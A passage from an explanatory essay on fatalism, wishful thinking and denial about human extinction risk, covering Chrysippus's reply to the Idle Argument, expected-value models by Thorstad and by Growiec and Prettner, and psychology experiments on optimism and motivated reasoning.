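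Chrysippus answered that some events are fated together. If Laius is fated to be the father of Oedipus, it makes no sense to add "whether or not he sleeps with a woman", because his sleeping with a woman must be fated too. If the wrestler Milo will compete at Olympia, he will have an opponent. Likewise, a patient may be fated to recover by calling a doctor. The argument's first premise ignores this possibility by assuming that anyone fated to recover would also have recovered without help.

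*Is Diogenianus (apud Eus., Praep. Ev. VI 8) a Source* (Ferreira, 2012) discusses further examples that the ancient critic Diogenianus attributed to Chrysippus. In one, somebody predicts that the boxer Hegesarchus will leave a match without a scratch. It would be absurd for Hegesarchus to fight with his arms down because of this prediction, since it assumes that he will guard himself well. A cheerful fatalist makes the same mistake by neglecting precautions because an expert expects humanity to survive the century. That forecast may already assume that people will take precautions.

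Chrysippus did allow that some fated events are simple, meaning they do not depend on other events in this way. His example, in Cicero's version, is that Socrates will die on a certain day whatever he does. This has puzzled scholars, because Socrates' death seems to depend on his drinking hemlock. David Sedley suggests that Socrates might have died on the same day in another way, for example by escaping from prison and then falling ill. Susanne Bobzien objects that this reading makes the fatalist's argument available again, because a patient could always say that his own death might be one of the simple events.

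Ferreira suggests that "simple" may apply to general descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. For example, "Humanity will die out one day" is a very general description, compatible with almost anything people do this year. "An engineered virus will kill everyone before 2100" is much more specific, because it requires somebody to make the virus and other people to fail to contain it. The near certainty of the first claim does not carry over to the second, which describes something people could prevent. They can have good reason to prevent it even if humanity will die out eventually, just as most patients have good reason to call a doctor even though they will all die one day.

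Some ancient philosophers were not satisfied with Chrysippus's reply. Carneades argued that if prior causes produce everything, nothing is in our power. Since some things clearly are in our power, he concluded that fate does not govern everything. Diogenianus thought that an event could not be both fated and up to us, just as something could not be both hot and cold. These are serious objections to the Stoic view of freedom, but a patient doesn't have to answer them before deciding whether to call a doctor. He only needs to know whether seeing a doctor makes patients more likely to recover.

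Another version of the argument doesn't rely on fate. It holds that because it is already either true or false that humanity will still exist in 2100, nothing anyone does now can matter. Aristotle considered a similar argument about whether a sea battle would take place, and on one interpretation he replied that such predictions are not yet true or false. A simpler reply is that a prediction can be true now because of what people will do later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who said in 1972 that the racehorse Red Rum would win the next year's Grand National. The prediction was true because Red Rum went on to win, and he still had to jump the fences to do so.

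### Doomed or safe

Applied to extinction, the Idle Argument fits into a table:

| | Humanity is doomed | Humanity is safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | Extinction, plus the cost of acting | Survival, minus the cost of acting |
| **Do nothing** | Extinction | Survival |

Doing nothing looks better in both cases because it gives the same result without any effort. This kind of reasoning is often sound. If a coat is too warm for both sunshine and rain, you can leave it at home without checking the forecast, since your choice of coat doesn't affect the weather.

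The table above is different because its columns are the outcomes people are trying to affect. Suppose the risk of extinction (the first column) is 10% if governments do nothing and 4% if they act. If survival is worth 100 and acting costs 1, the expected value of acting is 96 − 1 = 95, and the expected value of doing nothing is 90. Fatalists get a different answer because they use the same probability in both rows. They assume that acting doesn't change the odds, which is what they set out to prove.

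A decision table works better when its columns are possibilities that nobody's action can change. For example, a large asteroid either is or isn't on course for the Earth before anyone decides whether to build a spacecraft to deflect it. The spacecraft is a waste of money if the asteroid isn't on course, but might save everyone if it is. Doing nothing is now better in only one column, so the decision depends on how likely the asteroid is to hit, how well the spacecraft would work and how much it costs.

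A fatalist could reply that no spacecraft could stop the asteroid. That might be true of a particular asteroid, perhaps because it is too large or astronomers found it too late. But that is a claim about physics and engineering, and it needs more evidence than the fact that the future must turn out one way or the other.

### Does a high risk make effort pointless?

Many people who sound like fatalists hold a weaker view. They accept that effort could change the odds slightly, but think the effort is hardly worth making when disaster is so likely.

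Suppose eight billion people are alive and a programme lowers the chance of extinction from 90% to 89%. The expected number of deaths falls from 7.2 billion to 7.12 billion, so the programme saves 80 million lives in expectation. If it lowers the chance from 10% to 9%, expected deaths fall from 800 million to 720 million, which also saves 80 million. In general, reducing the risk to N people by d saves d × N lives in expectation, whatever the original risk.

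The two cuts may feel different because people want to remove a danger completely, or at least to be on the winning side. Kahneman and Tversky discussed a similar case in 1979, crediting it to the economist Richard Zeckhauser. Someone has to play Russian roulette but can pay to have one bullet taken out of the gun first. Most people feel they would pay much more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three, although each removes a one-in-six chance of death. If anything, they should pay more in the second case, because money is worth less to someone who will probably not live to spend it.

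Other dangers make a precaution less useful, but not pointless. Suppose an engineered virus has a 10% chance of destroying humanity this century, and all other dangers together have an independent 80% chance. The chance of surviving everything is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. Removing the virus raises it to 20%, a gain of two percentage points. If there were no other dangers, removing the virus would gain ten points. The precaution is worth a fifth as much because there is an 80% chance that the people it saves would die of something else. But in a population of 8 billion, two points still amounts to 160 million expected lives.

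A high forecast can also be misleading if it assumes that nobody will respond to it. An engineer who says a bridge has a 90% chance of collapsing within ten years usually means that the chance is 90% if no one repairs it. The forecast is a reason to repair the bridge, but a fatalist assumes that it already accounts for repairs and concludes that they will fail. When someone gives a very high probability of extinction, it is worth asking which precautions they have already taken into account.

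### When every century is just as dangerous

A much better argument reaches a conclusion that sounds a little like fatalism. The philosopher David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) uses a model by Toby Ord to show that reducing a risk can be less valuable when the risk is high. The argument counts future generations, unlike the calculation of lives saved above.

Suppose each century that humanity survives has the value v, each century carries the same risk of extinction r, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

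v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth 4v. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Now consider an action that cuts this century's risk by d but has no effect on later centuries. If people survive this century, they get its value, v, plus a future worth v(1 − r) ÷ r. Together these come to v ÷ r. The action makes that outcome more likely by d, so its value is

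d × v ÷ r

A cut of one percentage point is therefore worth 0.05v if the risk is 20% a century, and v if it is 1%. The same cut is worth twenty times as much in the safer world because the people it saves can expect to have many more descendants.

This isn't fatalism, because a fatalist thinks that d is zero. Thorstad assumes that the action works and asks how much it achieves. Even 0.05v is a twentieth of the value of a century of human life. He was arguing against the view that reducing existential risk is astronomically more important than other good causes, such as fighting poverty, and his conclusion allows that precautions can still be very valuable.

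In the model, a high risk now also does not by itself make a precaution less valuable. Suppose the risk is 90% this century but only 1% in every later one. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of the later ones is 99v. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is therefore worth 0.01 × (v + 99v) = v, the same as if this century's risk were also 1%. The precaution is worth less only if the risk in later centuries is high too.

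Thorstad tried several changes to the model that make reducing risk more valuable. In one, the value of each century grows steadily, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the present one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is then still worth only half of v. In another, the action cuts the risk by a tenth in every century. If the risk was originally 20%, that is worth only five-ninths of v, because humanity would still probably die out within a few centuries.

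The assumption that makes the most difference is that humanity is in a "time of perils", a short dangerous period followed by a much safer one. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
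| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, she has a 64% chance of surviving and should work hard to improve her odds. If it lasts a year, she has almost no chance of surviving whatever she does about today's risk, so it makes more sense to enjoy the time she has.

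It is hard to say whether the danger will pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would become wise enough to handle its own technology, but Thorstad thinks nobody has explained how this would reduce the risk enough. He takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. Aschenbrenner reasoned that as people get richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that the worst dangers come from technology, not consumption, and that safety research can itself be dangerous. For example, a spacecraft that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

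Readers of Thorstad's earlier version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, thought he was too quick to treat a constant high risk as normal. One pointed out that hardly anything stays that dangerous for long. A patient with a serious infection usually either dies or recovers, and even prisoners on death row don't face a one-in-four chance of dying in period after period. Another answered that this may be because anyone who survives such a long danger was probably never at such high risk, and that new technologies, unlike a single illness, could keep creating new dangers. Thorstad agreed that assuming every century has the same value would be unreasonable, but thought his conclusions would hold under many kinds of growth. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, has since extended the model to more complicated patterns of risk and growth to work out when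 reducing existential risk should be a global priority.

People could also misuse the result as a reason to be optimistic. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) describes the paper as showing that pessimism makes us less enthusiastic about reducing the risk. The model shows how much a reduction would be worth at different levels of risk, but it gives no reason to think the risk is low. Choosing a low estimate because it makes the work seem worthwhile would be a separate mistake.

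### Does danger make people impatient?

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that people who recognise the risk of extinction may become less willing to prevent it, because the risk makes them impatient. Most people prefer a benefit today to the same benefit in the future, partly because they might die before they receive it.

In the model, m is the chance that an individual dies in any year and M is the chance that everyone does. To a purely selfish person, a benefit next year is worth (1 − M)(1 − m) of the same benefit today, because it doesn't matter to her whether she dies alone or with everyone else. If she cares about her descendants as much as about herself, and each generation of her family replaces the last, the risk of her own death no longer makes a later benefit worth less to her, because somebody in the family will still enjoy it. Extinction would kill her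 descendants too, so a benefit next year is worth 1 − M of the same benefit today.

If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, a person should value a benefit in fifty years about 95% as much as the same benefit today. If the risk is 2% a year, she should value it 36% as much. Growiec and Prettner conclude that as people come to expect extinction, they will invest less in the distant future, including in projects that might prevent extinction.

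The risk of extinction makes people more impatient for future benefits because they don't know when extinction will happen. If everyone knew the exact year, they would have no reason to fear losing benefits due before then, though they would place no value on anything due afterwards.

Growiec and Prettner allow one exception to their paradox, for people who believe that a project will lower the risk. This exception is very large, since precautions against extinction are meant to lower the risk. If consumption stays the same, their formula values the future of a family of constant size at 1 ÷ M years of consumption, where M is the annual risk. With a risk of 10% a year, that is ten years, and a programme that permanently halves the risk raises it to twenty. At 1% a year, the same programme would raise it from one hundred years to two hundred. The family facing the higher risk gains fewer years,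 but the programme doubles the value of the future in both cases.

The paradox is more convincing for projects that take a long time to work. A government that expects extinction within a few decades might sensibly fund vaccines it can use next winter instead of training scientists whose research will only help in forty years, which would be impatient but not fatalistic.

The effect may also be quite small. Growiec and Prettner argue from theory and offer no evidence that people become less patient when they learn about extinction risk. By the estimates they cite, people in experiments discount the future by about 33% a year on average, while models of whole economies usually use about 5%. An extinction risk of 20% a century is only about 0.22% a year. Adding that to a 5% discount rate lowers the present value of $100 in fifty years from about $8.70 to about $7.90. The same risk would matter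 much more to a government that gave future people equal weight and discounted their welfare only because they might never exist.

### Does fatalism cause inaction or excuse it?

Most people don't seem to be fatalistic about extinction. In one survey, 92.4% thought that humanity could reduce the risk. Expecting the worst also doesn't necessarily stop people wanting to act. In the survey by Billet and colleagues, people who believed in a divinely caused end tended to support extreme action less, but those who believed the end was near did not. This is consistent with the idea that believing the outcome is beyond human control discourages people more than believing the danger is high.

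Mayer and Smith (2019), in *The influence of fatalistic beliefs about climate change on behavioural change*, used two surveys representing more than 50,000 people in 48 countries to test whether fatalistic beliefs affected people's behaviour and their willingness to pay to address climate change. They reasoned that people need to feel able to solve a problem before they will act, so even worried people might do nothing if they think climate change is unstoppable.

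Like Billet's survey, these studies can't easily show whether the belief or the behaviour comes first. A man who thinks climate change is unstoppable may keep his old car because he sees no point in replacing it. Or he may like his car and have adopted the belief because it stops him feeling guilty. Or he may be poor, and so both unwilling to pay for a new car and inclined to feel powerless.

Experiments with frightening messages can give better evidence, because researchers decide who hears which message. Psychologists who study such messages often distinguish between controlling a danger and controlling one's fear of it. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung can reduce the danger by quitting. If he thinks he can't quit, he can still reduce the fear by looking away or deciding that everyone dies of something. On this theory, frightening people without offering an effective remedy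 could push them towards fatalism.

In the 1960s, the psychologist Howard Leventhal and his colleagues gave students at Yale either frightening or milder information about tetanus. Some students also received a campus map showing where they could get vaccinated, and were encouraged to plan when they would go. These students were much more likely to get the vaccine. The map made an effective action easier to take. It can't have cured them of fatalism, because all the students had good reason to think that the vaccine worked. People who seem resigned to a danger may likewise sometimes be willing to act but not know where to start.

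It isn't clear how far this applies to extinction. A student who gets vaccinated removes most of her own risk in an afternoon, whereas a citizen who writes to her government about nuclear weapons changes the risk very slightly and will probably never know whether her letter helped. Telling her that the letter is as effective as a vaccine would be false. A more honest message would describe what governments or scientists could do and how ordinary people could help them. This might make her less fatalistic about the danger without leading her to overestimate her own part in reducing it.

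Researchers could test whether people use fatalism as an excuse. They could describe the same precaution to two groups, tell one that it would cost each household $5 a year and the other $500, and ask both whether it would work. The price doesn't affect whether the precaution works, though if anything, people might take a high price as a sign of quality. So if the second group is more inclined to say that nothing can stop the danger, some of its members are probably looking for a reason not to pay. To test whether fatalism also causes inaction, researchers could keep the price the same and give only one group good evidence that the precaution works. If that group offers more money, doubt about the precaution was holding people back.

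In ordinary life, fatalism often seems to be an excuse. Gottfried Leibniz complained in 1710 that people appealed to the necessity of fate to justify their vices. A smoker may say that he will die when his time comes, but he still wears a seat belt and takes his daughter to the doctor when she has a fever. He applies the belief only when rejecting it would mean giving up something he enjoys.

Fatalism that begins as an excuse for doing nothing can later stop people from acting when action would help. Suppose a smoker has spent twenty years telling himself that nothing he does will affect when he dies. If his doctor offers him a new drug that makes it easy to quit, he may not bother to ask how well it works. The same could happen with a danger to everyone. If most voters decide that nobody can prevent a pandemic, politicians will have little reason to pay for better vaccines. The next pandemic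 will then be harder to stop, and the voters will think they were right.

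## Wishful thinking and denial

Wishful thinking is believing something more strongly because one wants it to be true. Denial is a form of wishful thinking in which a person rejects a claim, despite good evidence for it, because accepting it would be unpleasant. Unlike a fatalist, who thinks that nothing can stop the danger, someone in denial thinks there isn't much danger.

Suppose a farmer will lose his wheat unless it rains this week. If he thinks rain is likely because he needs it, he is thinking wishfully. But a neighbour could easily mistake several other attitudes for wishful thinking. The farmer might hope for rain while putting the chance at one in five. He might expect rain because forecasters give it an 80% chance, which is justified optimism. He might avoid hearing the forecast, and so have no firm belief either way. Or he might tell his bank manager that rain is coming without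 believing it himself.

One way to test for wishful thinking is to change what a person wants while the evidence stays the same. Suppose a farmer who wants rain for his crop expects it to rain. If he sells the crop and then thinks rain is less likely, without having seen a new forecast, his wish was probably part of the reason he expected rain. This test is hard to apply to extinction, because almost everyone wants humanity to survive and researchers can't change that. They have mostly studied smaller threats, where they can decide who has something to lose.

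Insincere reassurance needs a different remedy from wishful thinking. An official who announces that a leaked virus is harmless, then quietly sends his children to stay with relatives, already understands the evidence, so showing him more of it won't make him tell the truth.

### How people keep out a frightening belief

Few people can believe something just by deciding to. Someone offered $1,000 to believe that the Moon is a hologram couldn't honestly collect the money. Wishes seem to affect beliefs indirectly, by influencing what people look at and when they stop looking. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning.

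A woman might read that a laboratory near her home stores a dangerous virus. Frightened, she looks for more information. If the next article is alarming, she stays frightened, so she checks the writer's qualifications and keeps reading. If it is reassuring, her fear fades and she has less reason to read on. Most subjects have at least one reassuring article, so she will probably find one and stop there. She will remember having read several articles and feel well informed.

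The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez demonstrated part of this process in 1992. Students tested their saliva with a strip of paper, supposedly to find out whether they lacked an enzyme. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Students who thought an unchanged strip meant bad news took longer to accept the result than students who thought it meant good news, and more of them repeated the test.

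Checking an alarming result again can be reasonable. Suppose a test is right 80% of the time, whether or not a danger is real. Someone who accepts any reassuring result, but believes an alarming one only if a second test agrees, will miss a real danger 36% of the time instead of 20%, but will raise a false alarm only 4% of the time instead of 20%. That might be worth it if false alarms do enough harm. An alarming result followed by a reassuring one leaves the odds of danger exactly where they started, so it is a mistake, though a tempting one, to feel that the second test has settled the matter.

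Some people avoid information that could confirm their fears. Huntington's disease is a fatal inherited illness, and the child of a parent who has it usually has a 50% chance of developing it. Emily Oster and colleagues reported in 2013 that few people at risk took the genetic test. There is no cure, so someone could reasonably prefer not to know. But the untested people were optimistic about their chances, and they went beyond avoiding information by making decisions about work, savings and children as if they did not have the disease.

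### What a false belief costs

A comforting belief is worth something to the person who holds it, and may cost her something if she acts on it. Let c be the value of the comfort, k the price of a precaution she would otherwise take, L her own loss if disaster strikes, and d the amount by which the precaution would lower its probability. Denial leaves her better off if:

c + k > d × L

Suppose a householder has a faulty boiler. Repairing it would cost $1,000 and lower her chance of fatal poisoning by one percentage point, and she values her life at $1 million. If ignoring the fault gives her comfort worth $100, she gains $1,100 from denial, including the money saved on the repair, but loses $10,000 in expectation, so she would do much better to admit the fault and repair the boiler.

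Now suppose the danger is nuclear war. She would lose just as much, but the most she can do is spend $20 worth of time writing letters, which might lower the risk by one in a billion. Denial gains her $120 and costs her a tenth of a cent. The economist Bryan Caplan has made a similar argument about voters, who can indulge a false belief with little harm to themselves because one vote hardly ever changes the result. He calls this rational irrationality.

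A choice that costs one person little can cost everyone a great deal when many people make it. If 100 million people in her position wrote letters and the effects added up, they would lower the risk of war by ten percentage points, which would be worth $100,000 to each of them. Each has given up that benefit for $120.

However, this calculation assumes that she cares only about herself. If the war would kill all eight billion people alive, lowering the risk by one in a billion saves eight lives in expectation. Someone who counts those lives has a strong reason to face the danger, even if she can do little about it. The temptation comes from having both little influence and little concern for strangers.

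Another difficulty is that she seems to need the truth in order to decide whether to deceive herself. Burgh and Melo (2024), in *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking*, handle this by giving a person two sets of probabilities. One set, q, fits the evidence. The other, p, is what she comes to believe. She chooses p to make her prospects look as good as possible, minus a penalty for moving away from q:

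expected value according to p − δ × (distance between p and q)

The number δ measures how hard she finds it to distort her beliefs. The result depends on how one measures the distance between two sets of probabilities. With the most common measure, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, her odds of disaster become:

chosen odds = odds on the evidence × e^(−G ÷ δ)

Here G is how much better safety would be than disaster, and e is about 2.718. If the evidence supports a 10% chance of disaster and G equals δ, she will believe the chance is about 4%. If G is three times δ, she will believe it is about 0.6%. The formula resembles Bayes's rule, but she multiplies the odds by a number based on how much she dislikes the disaster, not on the evidence, so the worse the disaster would be, the less likely she thinks it is.

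With this measure, she never quite rules out the disaster, but with other measures she can. In one of Burgh and Melo's examples, the good outcome is worth 4, the bad outcome is worth 0, and δ is 1. If the evidence makes the two equally likely, she gives the bad outcome a 2% chance under the first measure and no chance under another, the modified chi-squared distance. Nobody has shown which measure best describes human minds, so the model explains how complete denial could arise but not how often to expect it.

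The model also links wishful thinking to gambling. With the second measure, a person is indifferent between a certain payoff of 3 and an even chance of 4 or nothing, although the gamble is worth only 2 on average. If she takes the gamble, she becomes sure she will win, whichever outcome she bet on. A laboratory director might likewise decide to run a dangerous experiment and only then become certain that it is safe. Burgh and Melo mention a possibly similar real case, in which well-educated people who worked with hazardous chemicals greatly underestimated the danger.

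An observer who saw only a wishful thinker's choices could not tell her from a clear-headed person who enjoys risk. The observer would have to ask what she thinks the odds are to learn whether she has a mistaken belief or an unusual taste.

In this model the penalty depends on how far her beliefs move from the evidence, not on the harm caused by acting on them. A president and a pensioner with the same fears and the same δ would therefore deceive themselves equally. In the simpler calculation about boilers and letters, the president should be much more careful. Experiments can help decide between the two accounts.

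### Electric shocks and lost money

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, showed 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory a striped pattern for about a seventh of a second and asked whether it tilted left or right. In each round, one of the two tilts meant a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within the next few seconds. The answer had no effect on the shock, and accuracy could earn a bonus. The researchers kept switching which tilt was dangerous so that a general preference for answering "left" could not affect the result.

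People identified 72.3% of the safe patterns correctly but only 68.6% of the dangerous ones. Further experiments, run online, replaced the shock with a loss of money. The table shows how much more accurate people were when the pattern meant good news.

| Task | Threat or reward | People | Difference in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tilted pattern | Electric shock | 60 | 4 |
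| One tilted pattern | Losing money | 221 | 17 |
| Eight tilted patterns in a row | Losing money | 426 | 4 |
| Red and blue dots | Losing money | 407 | 8 |
| One tilted pattern | Losing money | 300 | 14 |
| One tilted pattern | Gaining money | 300 | −5 |

The last two rows come from one experiment in which both groups could earn the same amounts. One group started with £16 and lost 50p whenever the bad pattern appeared, while the other started with nothing and gained 50p whenever the good one did. Only the group that could lose money showed wishful thinking. The other group was slightly pessimistic, perhaps because some people hedged by betting that they had not seen the good pattern, which gave them a chance of the accuracy bonus if it had not appeared. The difference suggests that fear of a loss distorts judgment more than desire for a gain, and may explain why earlier experiments, which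 mostly offered prizes, had mixed results.

Wishful thinking was stronger when the patterns were harder to make out. In the tests with shocks, the effect was about eight points for the hardest patterns and small enough to be due to chance for the others.

In the first three experiments, Engelmann and colleagues made the bonus for accuracy up to 200 times larger, and wishful thinking did not fall. It should have fallen if people weighed the comfort of a belief against what they would lose by being wrong. People did notice the money, since they took longer to answer and reported concentrating more. According to Burgh and Melo's formula, larger losses should also have made people more wishful. Raising the possible loss from 10p to £5 made people more anxious, but it increased wishful thinking by only about 2.7 points, which could easily be chance.

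The dot task was different because people had time to count the dots. The 36 people who said they always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant wishful thinking. Among the 154 who sometimes counted, a larger bonus reduced wishful thinking. This evidence is weaker than the rest because people chose whether to count, but it suggests that high stakes reduce wishful thinking only if they make people look harder and looking harder can settle the question.

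If the same is true of larger dangers, a president is as prone to wishful thinking as anyone else unless he investigates. Even then, nobody can establish the chance of an engineered pandemic the way one can count dots, and the experiments suggest that ambiguous evidence allows the most wishful thinking. Findings about striped patterns may not apply to the end of the world, though, and Engelmann and colleagues themselves doubt that the size of the effect would carry over to particular cases. Their participants also correctly identified most of the patterns that frightened them, so their wishful thinking was much milder than denial.

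### Are people optimistic by nature?

Decades of research seem to show that most people are too optimistic about their future. In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On the whole, they thought they were more likely than average to experience good events, such as owning a home, and less likely to experience bad ones, such as having a drinking problem. If everyone judged correctly, these differences should cancel out across a whole population. *Why it won't happen to me*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists a 2020 replication of a related Weinstein study that found the same effect, but weaker.

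But repeating the method doesn't help if the method is faulty. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, ask readers to imagine people who know their own future perfectly. About 6% of people in Britain get lung cancer. On a scale from −3 (much less likely than average) to +3 (much more likely), the 6% who will get it circle +3, and the other 94% circle, say, −1. The average answer is then:

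0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

A researcher would call this group unrealistically optimistic, even though every member answered correctly. To balance the other answers, the unlucky few would have to circle a number above 15, and the scale doesn't go that high.

If this explains Weinstein's result, people should also seem pessimistic about rare good events, because most people will miss out on them. Harris and colleagues asked 102 female students at Cardiff University to rate their chances of experiencing 40 events compared with their peers, on a scale from −5 to +5. The students rated their chances below average for both bad events (−0.32) and good ones (−0.46). They thought they were more likely than their peers to own a home, which is common, and less likely to start work on more than £40,000, which is rare. Their estimates of how common each event was explained 58% of the variation between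 events, and its desirability explained nothing further. In two later studies, people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes compared with neutral ones, which is the opposite of denial.

Other research looks at how people respond to news. Participants estimate their chances of suffering various misfortunes, learn how common each one is, and then estimate again. Several studies found that people revised their estimates more when the news was good. Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argued that this too was a statistical artefact and found no sign of optimistic updating in five experiments of their own.

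Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, replied that the critics had used a list made up mostly of rare events. If an event happens to 10% of people, someone who guessed 60% can come down 50 points to reach the true figure, while someone who guessed 5% can go up only 5. This makes people seem to respond more to good news about misfortunes, and more to bad news about pleasant events, even if they are choosing numbers at random. Garrett and Sharot instead used everyday events that might happen in the next month, with frequencies spread evenly around 50%, and found that people favoured good news about both misfortunes and pleasant events.

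*Optimism where there is none* (Burton, Harris and colleagues, 2022) found lopsided updating even for events that nobody much wants or fears, which wishful thinking could not explain. Garrett and Sharot (2023) failed to reproduce that result and criticised the statistics behind it. The dispute is still open, but both sides accept that the method can mislead when events are rare, so it would be a poor way to study beliefs about extinction. The experiments with shocks and losses are better evidence because the researchers decided which outcome each person would fear.

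The psychologists Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued in 1988 that slightly too positive beliefs about themselves and their future help people stay happy and keep working. A person recovering from an injury may therefore have good reason to overrate her chances. A scientist working on pandemic prevention may also need encouragement, and believing that her work can succeed would help her, but believing that pandemics aren't dangerous would take away her reason for doing it.

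### A just world, and the fear of death

Some frightening claims also offend people's sense of fairness. Psychologists use the term "belief in a just world" for the conviction that people generally get what they deserve. An epidemic or a nuclear war that killed billions of children would contradict this belief, so someone who holds it strongly might doubt the danger rather than give up the belief.

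In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested whether belief in a just world can lead people to doubt climate change. They gave 97 Berkeley students a news article about global warming that ended with either terrible consequences or possible solutions. After the dire ending, students who believed strongly in a just world became more sceptical about global warming. After the hopeful one, students generally became less sceptical. But only the hopeful ending offered a remedy, so the students may have been reacting to helplessness rather than unfairness.

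A second experiment came closer to isolating the belief. In it, 45 participants unscrambled sentences suggesting either that the world is just or that it isn't, then watched alarming videos about warming. Those who had unscrambled the "just" sentences were more sceptical afterwards and less willing to reduce their own emissions. The sample was small, and other findings based on unscrambling sentences have often failed to replicate.

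A larger study by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) compared eleven short interventions on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. A message designed to provoke negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media more than any other intervention, but it reduced the effort they put into a tedious task that would get trees planted. The study did not test belief in a just world, so it is not a replication, but it suggests that "dire messages cause denial" is too simple as a general rule.

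Terror management theory offers another explanation for why people resist the thought of extinction. It holds that people cope with knowing they will die by holding on to something that will outlast them, such as a religion, a nation or a family. Human extinction would destroy most of these as well, so it should be especially hard to accept. The experiments on immortality by Lifshin and colleagues belong to this tradition.

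The experimental support for terror management theory has weakened. In a 1994 study, Americans who had written about their own death showed a stronger preference for a writer who praised the United States over one who criticised it. Seventeen laboratories repeated the experiment with 1,550 participants in a replication project called Many Labs 4. They found no such effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised on the procedure. This result does not refute the whole theory, and people may well fear death without showing it in their opinion of an essay, but the theory is not a safe basis for explaining why people ignore extinction.

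### Liking a technology

The affect heuristic is the habit of judging something by how one feels about it. As the first section described, people tend to rate technologies as good or bad all round, especially when they have to answer quickly. In another experiment from their 2000 paper, Finucane and colleagues told people about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. People who learned that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risks, though they had read nothing about risk. Information about risks likewise changed people's estimates of the benefits.

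Danger and usefulness often go together in the world, because people rarely keep a technology that is both dangerous and useless. Yet people tend to judge useful technologies as safer, most strongly when they are short of time. This suggests that they aren't working out that governments regulate valuable industries more carefully, though that would be a reasonable guess.

The affect heuristic can look like wishful thinking in a person who likes the technology. A biologist who loves her field may underestimate the chance that a virus will escape from a laboratory like her own. But a man who dislikes nuclear power and lives near a reactor may overestimate its danger even though he wants it to be safe, because his feeling about the technology shapes his estimate more than his wish about the outcome does. It can therefore exaggerate a catastrophic risk as easily as hide one.

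### Why so many people give a high figure

In surveys, the median member of the public puts the chance of human extinction this century at 5% or more. This doesn't look like denial, because if fear made people reject the worst outcomes most firmly, the typical answer should be close to zero.

People who state a 5% risk and live as if it were zero are not necessarily in denial. They may believe the figure but be fatalistic, busy or unsure what to do, none of which requires a false belief. Dillon and Tinsley's near-miss experiments do suggest that a person can give a sensible probability without feeling the danger, but that is different from believing the danger is smaller than it is. Support for the denial theory would need some evidence that a person's estimate falls when the danger becomes more frightening or harder to admit.

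A more promising idea is that people deny particular dangers rather than extinction in general. Someone whose salary depends on a hazardous laboratory has a motive to think the laboratory is safe, but loses nothing by agreeing that humanity might destroy itself somehow. Surveys about extinction as a whole would miss this kind of denial.

People may also be hopeful about themselves and gloomy about the world. In a Gallup poll in January 2020, 90% of Americans said they were satisfied with their own lives, but only about four in ten with how things were going in the country. This gap needn't be a bias, since people know their own lives directly and learn about the country largely from the news, which reports more disasters than quiet days. Optimism also seems to depend on how people feel about those whose future they are judging. *Sociality of future outcomes moderates the effects of warmth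 and competence* (Dricu, Jossen and Aue, 2022) describes people as too optimistic about the future of those they like or admire and pessimistic about the future of those they don't, and humanity includes both groups.

With many dangers, people can reasonably expect others to die without expecting to die themselves. A careful driver can expect thousands of road deaths and think hers is unlikely to be one of them. This reasoning fails for extinction because nobody survives it. Someone who sees a 5% chance that everyone will die in the next thirty years must see at least a 5% chance that she and her children will. Researchers could ask one group how likely humanity is to die out and another how likely their own families are to die in the same event. If the second group gave lower figures, people would be wrongly treating their families as exceptions.

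A survey of 18,981 people in 68 nations, reported in *Beliefs about a brighter future for all humanity as an evolutionary adaptation*, offers some support for a link between threat and hope. Haas, Lou and colleagues asked how well humanity would be doing in 1,000 years compared with now. People in places with a history of more infectious disease tended to be more positive, and differences in wealth, climate and population density did not account for this. Haas and colleagues suggest that a hopeful outlook helps people cope with the risk of disease, which would fit the idea that comforting beliefs are most attractive where life is most dangerous. But the finding is a correlation, and places that differ in disease also differ in religion, family life and much else.

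Hope about the distant future can also be hard to reconcile with the 5% figure. If the risk were 5% in every century, humanity would have only about a 60% chance of lasting 1,000 years. A person could consistently accept that and still expect the people alive then, if there are any, to have better lives. She could also think that the danger will pass. Or she may have answered each question separately without comparing her answers, in which case she may be neither in denial nor especially hopeful.

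## Failing to weigh the size of the loss

People who believe that humanity may die out can still misjudge how much that matters. One reason is scope neglect, in which concern barely grows when the number of victims grows greatly. Someone who hears that a fire killed ten people, and then learns that it killed a thousand, will be more upset, but not a hundred times more. This limit on feeling may be harmless, since nobody could function with grief in proportion to a massacre. It becomes an error when people judge how much they should do by how strongly they feel.

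### Three prices for saving birds

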